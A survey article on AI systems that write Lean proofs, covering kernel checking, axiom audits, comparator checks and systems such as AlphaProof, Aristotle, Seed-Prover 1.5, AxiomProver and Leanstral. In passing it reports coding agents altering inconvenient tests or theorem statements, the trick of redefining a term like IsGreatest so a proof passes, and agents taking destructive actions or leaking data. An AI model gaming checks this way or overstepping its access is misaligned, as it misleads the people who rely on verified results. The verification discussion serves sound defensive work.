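# Specialized theorem provers and general coding agents in formal mathematics

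## What formal proof is, and the two kinds of system that write it

Formal mathematics is mathematics in a language exact enough for a computer to check. Definitions, statements and proofs are written as code, and a program accepts or rejects each proof. Most AI work of this kind now uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026). Until about 2025, the AI systems that wrote Lean proofs were mainly ones that researchers had built and trained for that one job. By 2026, general assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, which people mostly use to write ordinary software, wrote them too. The purpose-built systems had meanwhile gained tools, language-model planners and the ability to run unattended for long periods. It is no longer obvious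 that a "narrow theorem prover" is a separate kind of system, or a safer one. The answer depends on how each system works, which is hard to follow without knowing roughly what a Lean proof is.

### A proof in five lines

Take the claim that a product is even whenever its second factor is even. The example comes from Mathematics in Lean's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online textbook. In the current version of the language it looks like this:

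```lean
theorem product_even : ∀ m n : ℕ, Even n → Even (m * n) := by
  rintro m n ⟨k, hk⟩
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first line names the theorem and states it: for all natural numbers m and n, if n is even, then m * n is even. The word `by` begins a proof made of tactics, which are instructions for constructing a proof. Lean's *Tactics* tutorial likens them to the directions in an ordinary written proof, such as "unfold the definition" or "apply the previous lemma". During the proof, Lean displays the remaining goals, each with the facts available for proving it. At the start, the only goal is the whole statement.

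`rintro` introduces arbitrary m and n and unpacks the assumption that n is even, which gives a number k and a fact, labeled `hk`, that n = k + k. The goal is now to prove that m * n is even, meaning that it is also some number added to itself. `use m * k` supplies m * k as that number, so the goal becomes m * n = m * k + m * k. `rw [hk]` rewrites n as k + k, which leaves m * (k + k) = m * k + m * k. `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, proves this equation and completes the proof, since no goals remain.

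Someone who can't see how to finish a proof can write `sorry` in place of the last line. Lean then closes the goal provisionally and prints a warning. A finished proof contains no `sorry`, but a large project can start as a chain of statements that each have `sorry` for a proof, and people or machines can fill the gaps in any order.

`Even` and `ring` come from Mathlib, the community library of formalized mathematics that most Lean proofs build on, rather than from Lean itself. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* put its size in 2026 at about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions. Without Mathlib, proving anything modern would be impractical, because the author would have to start by defining the real numbers. A good part of the skill in writing Lean is finding lemmas that somebody has already proved.

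### The kernel and the axioms

Tactics can be complex programs with bugs, so Lean does not rely on them for correctness. Running them produces a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic, and a small program called the kernel checks that term. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on Lean's internals, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in that logic and check them. A mistake in the tens of thousands of lines of code around the kernel can make a proof fail but should not make a false one pass. The kernel checks machine-written proofs the same way as human-written ones, so researchers can let an unreliable model produce thousands of attempts and keep the one that works.

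Every proof rests on axioms, which the logic accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes logically equivalent propositions equal, `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once a construction has grouped them together, and `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any collection known to be non-empty. A file can also declare its own axioms, and a proof that uses them establishes its theorem only if they are sound. Lean also turns `sorry` into an axiom, named `sorryAx`.

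### What a successful check certifies

When the kernel accepts a proof, this establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, given the definitions in the file and its imports. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that acceptance does not show that the statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is new or important. A formal statement that does not express what the mathematician meant is called a misformalization, and a valid proof of it answers a different question from the intended one.

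Small changes are enough to make a formal statement mean something other than what was intended. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gives the example of `IsGreatest`, Mathlib's term for the largest element of a set. If a file redefines it to mean only "belongs to the set", a theorem about a maximum reads exactly as before but becomes far easier to prove. Accidental errors, such as a forgotten condition or a definition that behaves oddly at zero, have the same effect.

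Nothing guarantees that a Lean file matches the accompanying paper. The paper could use a different proof or claim a more general theorem, and the kernel would still accept the file. A reader who wants to rely on the result has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it depends on, with the English statement.

Further tools can remove some of the remaining doubt. Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. The Lean reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class, which is a sensible default for the output of a system optimized to get proofs accepted.

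The easiest extra check is an axiom audit. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If the list includes `sorryAx`, there is a gap in the proof or in something it depends on, which may be an imported lemma. The audit matters because Lean's editor can mark a theorem as proved when its own proof is complete but a lemma it depends on still contains `sorry`. The audit also reveals proofs that rely on compiled code for a calculation, which increases the amount of software one has to trust.

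In Lwin's tests of coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 5 at a high effort setting passed all 100 software correctness tasks under the benchmark's rules. Only 89 of the proofs kept to the three standard axioms. The other 11 could have used lemmas already in the repositories that depend on extra axioms, so the agent did not necessarily cheat. The figures come from a company testing its own product, although the agent ran without that product here.

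A comparator performs a stricter check, using two files. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, the challenge, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the other party supplies a solution file. The program builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits the damage hostile code can do, and exports the result. It then confirms that every definition used in the theorem's statement is identical in the two files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The `IsGreatest` trick fails because the redefined term would not match the one in the challenge. The user can add a second, independently written kernel called nanoda, so that a false proof would get through only if both kernels had a bug. Lean's *Comparator* documentation traces the tool to a series of AI mathematics competitions, whose organizers needed to judge machine-written Lean without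 trusting it.

The weak point is now the challenge file, because if it misstates the problem, comparator will confirm a proof of the misstatement. A participant in a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, the Lean community's forum, warned that letting an AI generate challenge files looks like "an easy trap for correctness". Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof need particular care. Suppose the challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and leaves a blank for the answer along with a theorem that the hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. A solver can fill the blank with "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the equivalence in one step, which passes every automatic check without settling whether the hypothesis is true. The comparator documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, for such problems.

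### Specialized provers and general coding agents

A specialized prover is a system with at least one component trained specifically to produce formal proofs. In the classic design, as Yao describes it, the model is trained by reinforcement learning. It attempts to prove many statements, and rewards for completed proofs make the kinds of step that succeed more likely. The model has few tools, mainly Lean itself and perhaps a search over known lemmas. It works within a tree search that tries a tactic, checks the resulting goals, and backtracks when a branch fails to lead to a proof. AlphaProof follows this design. Some later provers drop the explicit search and rely on the model's own reasoning to find a proof.

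A general coding agent uses a general language model with no training specific to one proving product. It can edit files, run commands and often reach a network. Like a programmer, it writes code, compiles it, reads the errors and tries again. The software that supplies its tools, memory, budgets and stopping rules is called the harness. A harness may also start subagents, which are separate instances of the model that each take one part of a larger task. Yao dates the approach in Lean to COPRA, which gave GPT-4 feedback from the proof environment and a way to look up lemmas without changing the model.

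The boundary between the two kinds of system is not sharp. A general model has very likely seen Lean code and many mathematical problems in training, though companies disclose little about how much. Jiang and colleagues sort mathematical AI systems into four categories, which they describe as overlapping. In *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) reserve the specialized label for systems tied to one closed area, such as AlphaGeometry, which solves problems in Euclidean geometry and would need substantial rebuilding to do anything else. They class language models trained for mathematics as general-purpose, along with agents that prove theorems, so a Lean prover falls on the general side of their division even though it is narrower than a coding assistant.

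Coding agents are suited to writing formal proofs mostly because a Lean proof is a program. It is stored in files with imports and dependencies, it breaks when something upstream changes, and the compiler reports what is wrong and where. Much of the work is navigating a large body of existing code. In two exploratory evaluations, Lwin found that navigation took up 51 to 65% of an agent's tool calls, and compilation only 10 to 20%. When Lwin's framework ran Opus 5 on PutnamBench, a set of 672 formalized problems from an undergraduate competition, all 672 proofs were eventually accepted, at an average cost of $4.72 each. The median accepted proof took 7 compilations, and one took 56. This was a single run, so it doesn't show the variance, but it shows that a general model can solve many competition problems by compiling and revising its proofs.

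Proving suits an agent better than programming does in one respect, because the result can be checked more reliably. Code can pass its tests and still be wrong, but a Lean proof that passes the kernel proves the statement as written. Yao notes that coding agents have a record of avoiding or altering inconvenient tests, and the equivalent in Lean is to alter the statement.

### Open problems as a testing ground

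Competition problems have known answers, and their solutions may be in a model's training data. Much of the work on open questions in 2025 and 2026 drew on the Erdős problems, which Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed and the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a public website. They are short to state and vary enormously in difficulty, and some listed as open turn out to have answers in older papers that nobody had connected with them. A claim to have "solved an Erdős problem" can therefore mean a new proof or a successful literature search, and Jiang and colleagues distinguish the two. Formal Conjectures, a public repository that Google DeepMind started, holds conjectures written as Lean statements, including many Erdős problems, with `sorry` where a proof would go. It gives provers a ready supply of targets, but misformalization is a practical worry because nobody has a proof to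 test the statements against.

### Four questions to ask of every case

Announcements in this field tend to report a theorem and a system's name. Jiang and colleagues argue for assessing the whole workflow, including the tools, resources, human interventions and review. Four questions cover most of it.

1. What did the developers train for proving? The answer may be the main model, a small helper, or nothing at all.
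2. What could the system touch? An agent with a shell and a network connection can look up a solution as well as find one. Lwin's framework therefore hides reference solutions and blocks outside traffic except to the model's provider.
3. How long did it run unattended? One of Lwin's larger results, a proof that runs to 233 files and about 28,600 lines, involved an operator who restored checkpoints and gave strategic guidance. Lwin reports it as an assisted development, which is more candid than the line count alone would have been.
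4. Who checked what? The kernel checks the derivation and a comparator can check that the statement is the trusted one. Somebody still has to check the meaning, and that somebody is increasingly another model.

People concerned with AI safety care about the answers because a narrow system seems to offer the mathematics without most of the danger. A program that can only emit proofs for a kernel to accept or reject has few ways to hurt anyone. Some risk remains because Lean code can perform arbitrary actions while it builds, which is why comparator has a sandbox. A general agent with access to files, a shell and the internet has many more ways to cause harm, and Yao cites cases in which such agents took destructive actions or inadvertently made sensitive information public. Whether a given prover deserves less caution depends on how it is limited. The limits may be in its training, abilities,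 tools or permitted use, and a system can be narrow in one of these and broad in the rest.

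## AlphaProof, a purpose-built prover

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built to write Lean proofs, is the clearest example of a narrow prover. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and their combined score matched a silver medalist's. DeepMind published most of the technical details only in November 2025, in the *Nature* paper *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025).

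### A proof as a one-player game

AlphaProof treats proving as a game. The position is Lean's display of the remaining goals, and a move is one tactic. Both are text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or a new position. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so a proof in eight tactics scores −8 and shorter proofs score better.

A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the position as input and produces a policy and a value. The policy is a set of tactics worth trying. The value is an estimate of the score from that position to the end of the proof. In the evenness proof above, the position after `rintro` needs three more tactics, so a good value estimate would be −3. A good policy would include `use m * k`.

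A tree search uses both outputs. In each round it walks down from the original statement to a position it has not yet expanded, and the network suggests six tactics there. Lean tries them. The search throws away those that fail and merges those that lead to the same position. It then uses the value estimate for the expanded position to update the statistics of every step on the path. On the way down, at a position *s*, it picks the tactic *a* with the highest value of

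$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Q is high when the proof looks nearly finished. It equals 1 with one tactic left and about 0.91 with ten left. N counts how often the search has taken a step, so the second term favors tactics the search has rarely tried, and c(s) sets the weight of this exploration. π is the probability the network gave the tactic. In their supplement, Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, which almost erases the differences between these probabilities. A tactic with probability 0.001 keeps about 97% of the weight of one with probability 1. The network therefore guides the search mainly by which tactics it suggests and by its value estimates.

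AlphaProof's design comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A prover has no opponent and never has to commit to a move, so AlphaProof keeps a single search tree for the whole proof attempt.

Unlike board games, proofs can also split into parts that must each be solved. To prove "P and Q", one has to prove both P and Q. AlphaProof represents such a split as an AND node, where every branch of the search tree needs a proof. Lean makes a separate copy of the position for each subgoal, with a placeholder in place of the others, and AlphaProof searches each copy separately. The value of an AND node is the value of its hardest subgoal. If two subgoals need three and eight tactics, the node is worth −8 rather than the sum, −11. This rewards an even division of the work, since two subgoals of five tactics each count as −5, while subgoals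 of one and nine count as −9. The search also favors the unproved subgoal that looks hardest, which is sensible because one unprovable subgoal makes work on the others useless.

Some of the resulting proofs are very short. For an inequality from the 2020 olympiad, AlphaProof cited Mathlib's weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, then called `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities, with a few algebraic facts as hints. The longer proofs are nearly unreadable. The score is based on the number of tactics, not characters, so packing a lot into a single line carried no penalty.

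### Training

DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of public code and mathematical text, going through the data roughly 50 times. The developers removed all Lean code from this data to keep out formal solutions to the test problems. The network then learned Lean by imitating about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib.

To improve beyond imitation, AlphaProof needed problems to practice on. A prover needs a new statement each time, unlike a chess program, which can start every game from the same position. People had formalized far too few statements, so DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, to translate problems from English into Lean. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The model then produced more translations, and where an expert version existed, a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove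 the two equivalent. DeepMind added the translations that passed this check to the training data. Over the project, the translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem.

Many of the translated statements must have been wrong. Experts checked the translator's single attempt at each of 50 past IMO problems and judged 60% correct overall, with 81% correct in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. A mistranslation does much less harm in training than it would in a published theorem, because AlphaProof can still practice by proving or disproving the mistranslated statement. It attempted disproofs half the time.

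In the main training phase, a scheduler handed out statements, favoring new ones and ones that AlphaProof solved only sometimes, and raised the search budget after each failure. The network trained only on proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), on top of about 100,000 for the translation. Together, the two would have taken a single chip nearly 500 years. Hubert and colleagues concede that training on this scale is probably out of reach for most academic groups.

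### Further training on one problem

When searching longer isn't enough, AlphaProof can train itself on the specific problem. Gemini, using 791 example pairs, writes variants of the target: special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas, and analogous problems. A simpler program adds others by systematically changing the assumptions or the goal. Promising variants are used to generate more for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands for each target. A copy of the trained network then goes through the same reinforcement learning as before, but only on the target and its variants, until it proves the target or the budget runs out. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning and compare it to how mathematicians solve an easier related problem first.

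The table gives the share of problems solved at different budgets. MiniF2F contains high-school competition problems, formal-imo contains 258 non-geometry problems from past IMOs, and the Putnam set contains 189 undergraduate competition problems that the developers kept out of training.

| Average computation per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
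| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialized prover from 2025, had solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. AlphaProof lost its lead when Opus 5 did better in Lwin's complete run of PutnamBench. That comparison may overstate Opus 5's advantage, since DeepMind kept Lean solutions away from AlphaProof and nobody has shown that Opus 5 was never exposed to any.

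### The 2024 olympiad

Old competition problems can appear in training data in ordinary English even when their Lean versions don't. The 2024 olympiad was a cleaner test because DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the organizers released the problems.

People then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had agreed to this beforehand because the test was about solving the problems, not translating them. On the first day, none of the experts' attempts to translate Problem 5, a combinatorics problem, succeeded. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked so many standard notions, such as incircles, that stating many olympiad geometry questions was impractical.

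Four of the five remaining problems required an answer as well as a proof. Problem 2 asks for all pairs of numbers with a certain property, and the Lean proof shows that (1, 1) is the only one, but that answer had to be proposed before it could be proved. DeepMind used the public Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python, to generate 500 candidate answers per problem. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6, the hardest of the contest. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), credited AlphaProof with "determining the answer". According to the later paper, a general model proposed the answers and AlphaProof tested them.

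Once the candidates were narrowed down, AlphaProof used test-time training to prove Problems 1, 2 and 6, taking two to three days on each. Only five human contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

Students get nine hours for all six problems. Scientific American reported that AlphaProof needed more than 60 hours for some of them, and quoted Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist and one of the two judges, as saying that people with that much time would have scored higher. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard congratulated the developers on the advance but made the same point in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a discussion in the Lean community's forum. Both are right that the silver-medal score was not achieved under the students' conditions. The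 time limit matters less to whether a machine could find such proofs at all, and AlphaProof's success on Problem 6 was new evidence that it could.

AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Scientific American suggested that such problems are hard to express in Lean, but that can't be the whole explanation, because experts had formalized these two by hand. AlphaProof may also have had poorer practice material in combinatorics, because the translator was weakest there. Even at the largest budget, it solved only 20% of past IMO combinatorics problems, against 76% in number theory. *AlphaProof and the IMO* instead argues that the medium and hard problems AlphaProof missed were the ones that required more creativity. The published results don't settle which explanation is right.

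### The four questions

DeepMind trained AlphaProof's main model to prove theorems, and trained it again for each hard problem, but the system also relied on general training. The network was first trained on ordinary code and mathematics. Gemini translated nearly all the practice problems into formal statements, without which the main training would have had about 3,500 problems, all formalized by hand. Gemini also wrote many of the problem variants and the candidate answers. Every problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 required finding an answer as well as proving it, so the system depended on a general model each time.

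AlphaProof's actions were far more limited. It could only apply Lean tactics to a statement that somebody else had fixed. It could introduce auxiliary claims and objects within a proof, or switch to proving the negation. It could not browse, open a shell to run programs of its choice, or revise the question. It also could not add new concepts to the library, a limitation that Hubert and colleagues identify as a major obstacle to research mathematics. Gemini used Python, but only outside the prover. However, Lean code can do more than prove theorems, so letting AlphaProof enter any tactic as text restricted it less than it might seem.

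AlphaProof ran for two to three days on each problem it solved. The published protocol mentions no human help with the proofs between formalization and judging. This differs from leaving a coding agent alone for three days, because AlphaProof only chose the next tactic and fixed software handled everything else.

The Lean kernel verified each proof. Because the search relied on private axioms to close unfinished goals and to switch to disproof, a separate final run checked the complete file and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Gowers and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, awarded full marks under the official rules. The match between the Lean statements and the English originals depended on the experts who wrote the Lean versions. Humans also wrote the explanatory comments in the proofs that DeepMind released in 2024, as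 Wieser (2025) pointed out in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*. In the same discussion, a reader who pasted one of the published proofs into a current version of Lean got an error because a tactic had changed. Rechecking these proofs requires the matching versions of Lean and Mathlib.

DeepMind's 2025 olympiad entry, a version of Gemini called Deep Think, wrote its proofs in ordinary English rather than Lean and scored 35 out of 42, as participants noted in the forum thread *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025). DeepMind had given the model extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and access to a collection of good solutions, according to the company statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* cautioned that language models had not clearly caught up with AlphaProof, since the 2025 entrants had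 failed on the hardest problem. In May 2026, however, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that many of the advances in the field came from general models with no special mathematical training. AlphaProof remained in use as a tool that a language model could call.

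## Purpose-built provers that became agents: Aristotle, Seed-Prover 1.5 and AxiomProver

AlphaProof used Gemini to produce practice problems and candidate answers, but not to search for proofs. During 2025, developers of specialized provers began using language models in the search as well, to plan proofs, split them into lemmas and revise the plan when part of it failed. They also gave the provers tools such as library search and Python. By the end of the year, some of these provers worked much like coding agents, although their developers had trained them specifically to prove theorems.

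### Aristotle

Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, tested its prover Aristotle on the six problems of the 2025 olympiad. Aristotle produced verified solutions to five, which would have earned a human contestant a gold medal. The prover combines a Lean search, a system that plans proofs in ordinary language, and a geometry solver (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025).

The search takes Lean code that contains `sorry` and tries to replace each one with a proof. It works much like AlphaProof's search, including the option of disproving a goal, but uses a far larger model to guide it, with over 200 billion parameters in the olympiad runs. The model also reasons in ordinary language before each step and writes comments alongside the Lean code. At later steps it can reread the comments but not its earlier reasoning. Harmonic had to force the model to write comments early in training,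 but it kept writing them later when only proofs were rewarded, which is reasonable evidence that they help.

Olympiad proofs are often too long for the search alone, so Aristotle also has a procedure for breaking them up:

1. A language model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. It reorganizes the proof into a sequence of lemmas, each of which should have a very short proof.
3. It translates the lemma statements into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages.
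4. The search tries to prove the lemmas, then the theorem with their help.
5. If the theorem is still unproved, the language model sees which lemmas the search managed to prove, keeps those, and writes new ones.

This works even when the informal proof is wrong. One informal argument for Problem 4 of the olympiad failed to distinguish a sequence that decreases at some point from one that keeps decreasing. Aristotle repaired the error while formalizing the argument and kept the main idea. A mistaken plan takes extra computing time, but it can't put a false lemma into the finished proof.

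Like AlphaProof, Aristotle can retrain its model on a hard problem, but it learns from its own attempts at the problem and its lemmas rather than from specially written variants. Its geometry solver, Yuclid, works outside Lean. It applies geometric rules to a diagram and uses algebra to derive further facts about lengths and angles.

Aristotle's ability to disprove statements has been useful outside competitions. When Harmonic ran the system on several chapters of a Lean textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, it found four exercises that were false as written and gave a counterexample to each.

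Harmonic offers Aristotle as a public service through a Python library and a command-line tool. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) tests the service on an olympiad problem about a grasshopper. The underlying search needs Lean code with gaps to fill, but the service also has a conversational interface. *Positivity and negativity for $h$-bases for $n$* (2026), a number theory paper, describes mathematicians using both. Two of its authors, at least one of them at Harmonic, used Aristotle to obtain the first proofs of several results, already verified in Lean. The third, M. B. Nathanson, questioned Aristotle about its reasoning through the conversational interface, then developed new proofs that borrowed some of its methods. The paper calls Aristotle a "formal reasoning agent", which describes this use better than "theorem prover".

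Harmonic trained the search model for proving, with reinforcement learning on statements that software had translated into Lean, and tuned the olympiad version further on contest mathematics. But the model began as a pretrained language model, and the planning also draws on general language ability. For problems that required an answer, a language model with mathematical programming tools proposed candidates, as Gemini had done for AlphaProof. Achim and colleagues describe the scale of the olympiad runs in terms of parallel attempts and rounds of revision rather than hours. The only human formalization step was translating the problem statements into Lean by hand. Lean then checked every solution except the geometry one, which Yuclid itself verified.

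### Seed-Prover 1.5

Seed-Prover, from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, also proved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. Achim and colleagues noticed that it shared many elements with Aristotle, including lemmas, informal reasoning and a separate geometry solver. The main difference was that Seed-Prover wrote an entire proof, sent it to Lean and revised it, while Aristotle built its proofs one step at a time. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that both approaches are inefficient, because a step-by-step prover calls Lean too often and a whole-proof prover calls it too rarely. The new version submits one lemma at a time.

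The model can send a lemma to Lean, search Mathlib by meaning rather than exact wording, or run a Python script, for example to test a claim on small numbers. It chooses which tool to use and when. The software around it stores each lemma that Lean accepts, so the model can reuse it without writing it out again. An attempt ends when Lean accepts the theorem, or when the model has used 28 tool calls or about 64,000 tokens. A coding agent works in much the same way, with a wider choice of tools.

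ByteDance trained the model to work like this through agentic reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on the outcome of a whole sequence of reasoning and tool calls. The developers started with the previous Seed-Prover and used synthetic examples to teach it the format of the tools. They then had it attempt theorems, with a reward of 1 if Lean verified a complete proof and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't measure whether a particular search or script was useful, so the model has to learn that from which attempts succeed. They removed theorems that the model already proved easily or could never prove, to keep the practice useful.

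Over more than 1,000 training steps, Seed-Prover 1.5's success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average attempt fell from about 15 tool calls to 10, and from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. Later versions searched Mathlib less often while proving more, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized much of what it used to look up. It still made about ten searches per attempt on a set of graduate-level algebra problems, compared with one or two on Putnam problems.

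For harder theorems, ByteDance added two more models. One, a version of ByteDance's general language model Doubao-Seed-1.6 optimized for mathematical proofs, writes proofs in ordinary language. The other converts those proofs into a Lean sketch, a file in which the main theorem follows from several lemmas that each still have `sorry` in place of a proof. The Lean agent then tries to prove or disprove every lemma. If it disproves one, the sketch model revises the sketch. If it can neither prove nor disprove a lemma, the system splits that lemma into smaller ones in the same way.

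Lean can check that a sketch compiles, but not that it is a good plan, so language models judged the sketches during training. The sketch model was rewarded only if its sketch compiled, contained at least three lemmas, and received a score of at least 0.7 out of 1 from the judge. A sketch failed automatically if the natural-language prover found any of its lemmas to be false.

The planning made a large difference. The Lean agent alone proved 359 of the 660 problems then in PutnamBench, and the full system proved 580, or 88%. The full system also had a larger budget, about ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem, so planning may not explain the whole gain. Chen and colleagues contrast this result with AlphaProof's 56%, but the comparison is looser than they suggest because the two systems faced different sets of Putnam problems and ran on different chips. Still, Seed-Prover 1.5 reached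 its score without retraining for each hard problem.

The system solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam competition, which took place too late to be in the training data, within nine hours. It solved only 33% of problems at or beyond the level of a PhD qualifying exam. The developers noted that olympiad and Putnam problems are designed so that solvers don't need to know particular research papers, whereas progress in mathematics usually requires combining results from many of them. They also judged the Erdős problems it had solved to be relatively simple.

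All three models in Seed-Prover 1.5 were trained for proof work, but only the agent and the sketch model were trained for Lean. The agent could use Lean, a fixed version of Mathlib and Python; the paper mentions no web browser or general shell. Some searches on PutnamBench lasted up to 53 hours. Lean checked the proofs. The formal statements came from the benchmarks, whose maintainers were responsible for ensuring that they matched the English versions.

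### AxiomProver

Axiom Math has published much more about AxiomProver's inputs and outputs than about how it works. The user supplies a file describing the problem, and sometimes a second file that sets the Lean version. AxiomProver returns the formal statement of the theorem in `problem.lean` and the proof in `solution.lean`.

In several cases the input contained no proof. For *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), AxiomProver received only an English statement of the main theorem, which the authors believe to be new, and proved it in Lean. The paper's wider conclusions also use classical results that the authors cite but do not formalize. For *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026), the problem statement left out the formula, so AxiomProver had to find it as well as prove it. For *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026),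 AxiomProver received only a file stating three theorems.

The word "autonomous" is less informative in other cases. Kenny Lau's appendix to *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026) says that AxiomProver produced the formal proof from an English statement of the theorem, but the input files also included a first draft of the paper with the human proofs. AxiomProver may have worked without help during the run, but translating an existing argument is a different achievement from finding one. *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026) is clearer about the division of labor. It describes AxiomProver's task as autoformalization and says that the system did not choose the theorems or organize the paper.

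These protocols don't specify which models AxiomProver's agents use, how the agents divide up a proof, what training they have had or how long they run, so AxiomProver could be either a specialized prover or a set of general models in a well-designed harness. Liu (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, lists it among proprietary systems that depend on extensive training for the field, which would make it a specialized prover. But Liu was announcing a competing system and gives no evidence about Axiom's models.

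The company has been more open about its Lean tools. *AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service with 14 tools for working with Lean code, which Axiom used when it scored 12 out of 12 on the 2025 Putnam problems. Numina-Lean-Agent, which uses only general models, later matched that score. The service runs each request in isolation and supports several versions of Lean and Mathlib at once. It also checks the two output files to confirm that the solution proves the theorems left open in the problem file and has not changed the definitions.

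However, AxiomProver normally writes the problem file itself, so a mathematician still has to check that file against the intended theorem. Understanding the proof takes more work. *Almost all primes are partially regular* had a verified theorem before it had an explanation of it. The paper reports that AxiomProver's proofs did not resemble the account intended for readers, and that turning one into a paper was "not a matter of reformatting".

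### Leanstral

The French company Mistral AI trained Leanstral for work in real Lean repositories rather than on isolated competition problems. Users can run it as an agent inside Vibe, Mistral's command-line coding assistant. The later version, *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, comes with instructions to start it inside a Lean project and ask for "any coding task", such as a proof. The instructions include a `--yolo` option that automatically approves all of its changes, with a warning to be careful. Vibe can also connect Leanstral to other tools through MCP, a common standard for giving models access to outside software.

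Leanstral therefore combines training for one field with nearly all the access of a coding assistant. It can edit a project's files, and the user decides what else it can access, how long it runs unattended and how carefully anyone reviews its changes. Lean can check the proofs, but it can't check whether an edited definition still has the intended meaning.

Mistral AI's case for training such a model is mainly about cost. Leanstral has about 119 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token, which makes it cheap to run. Mistral argues that it can make many attempts in parallel, keep those that Lean accepts, and so compete with closed models on price. This reasoning is sound when rejecting a failed attempt costs little. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected cost of a proof is *c/p*. A small model whose attempts cost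 a fiftieth as much and succeed a tenth as often would produce proofs at a fifth of the price. The advantage disappears on theorems that the small model almost never proves, even over many attempts. Whether Leanstral saves money therefore depends on the difficulty of the theorems and the price of general models.

### Where trained provers still lead

In December 2025, trained provers had a clear lead over general models in simple setups. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) tested simple recipes for coding agents on PutnamBench, and the best found 213 proofs. Seed-Prover 1.5 found 580, but it used an elaborate workflow and a large budget. In August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) announced that the company's prover had solved all 672 problems in the enlarged benchmark and taken first place. Aleph was fine-tuned to prove properties of computer code, and this training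 evidently carried over to competition mathematics. By then, however, a model could get a perfect score without being trained for proofs, as Opus 5 did in Lwin's run.

Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph cost an average of $73.98 per problem, including failed attempts, about 16 times Lwin's figure of $4.72 for Opus 5. Aleph also called Lean an average of 2,538 times per proof, while the median proof in Lwin's run took 7 compilations. Both sets of figures come from companies testing their own products, and the companies may count costs differently. Aleph also found 28 problems whose Lean statements didn't match the English and proposed corrections, which people checked and the benchmark's maintainers accepted.

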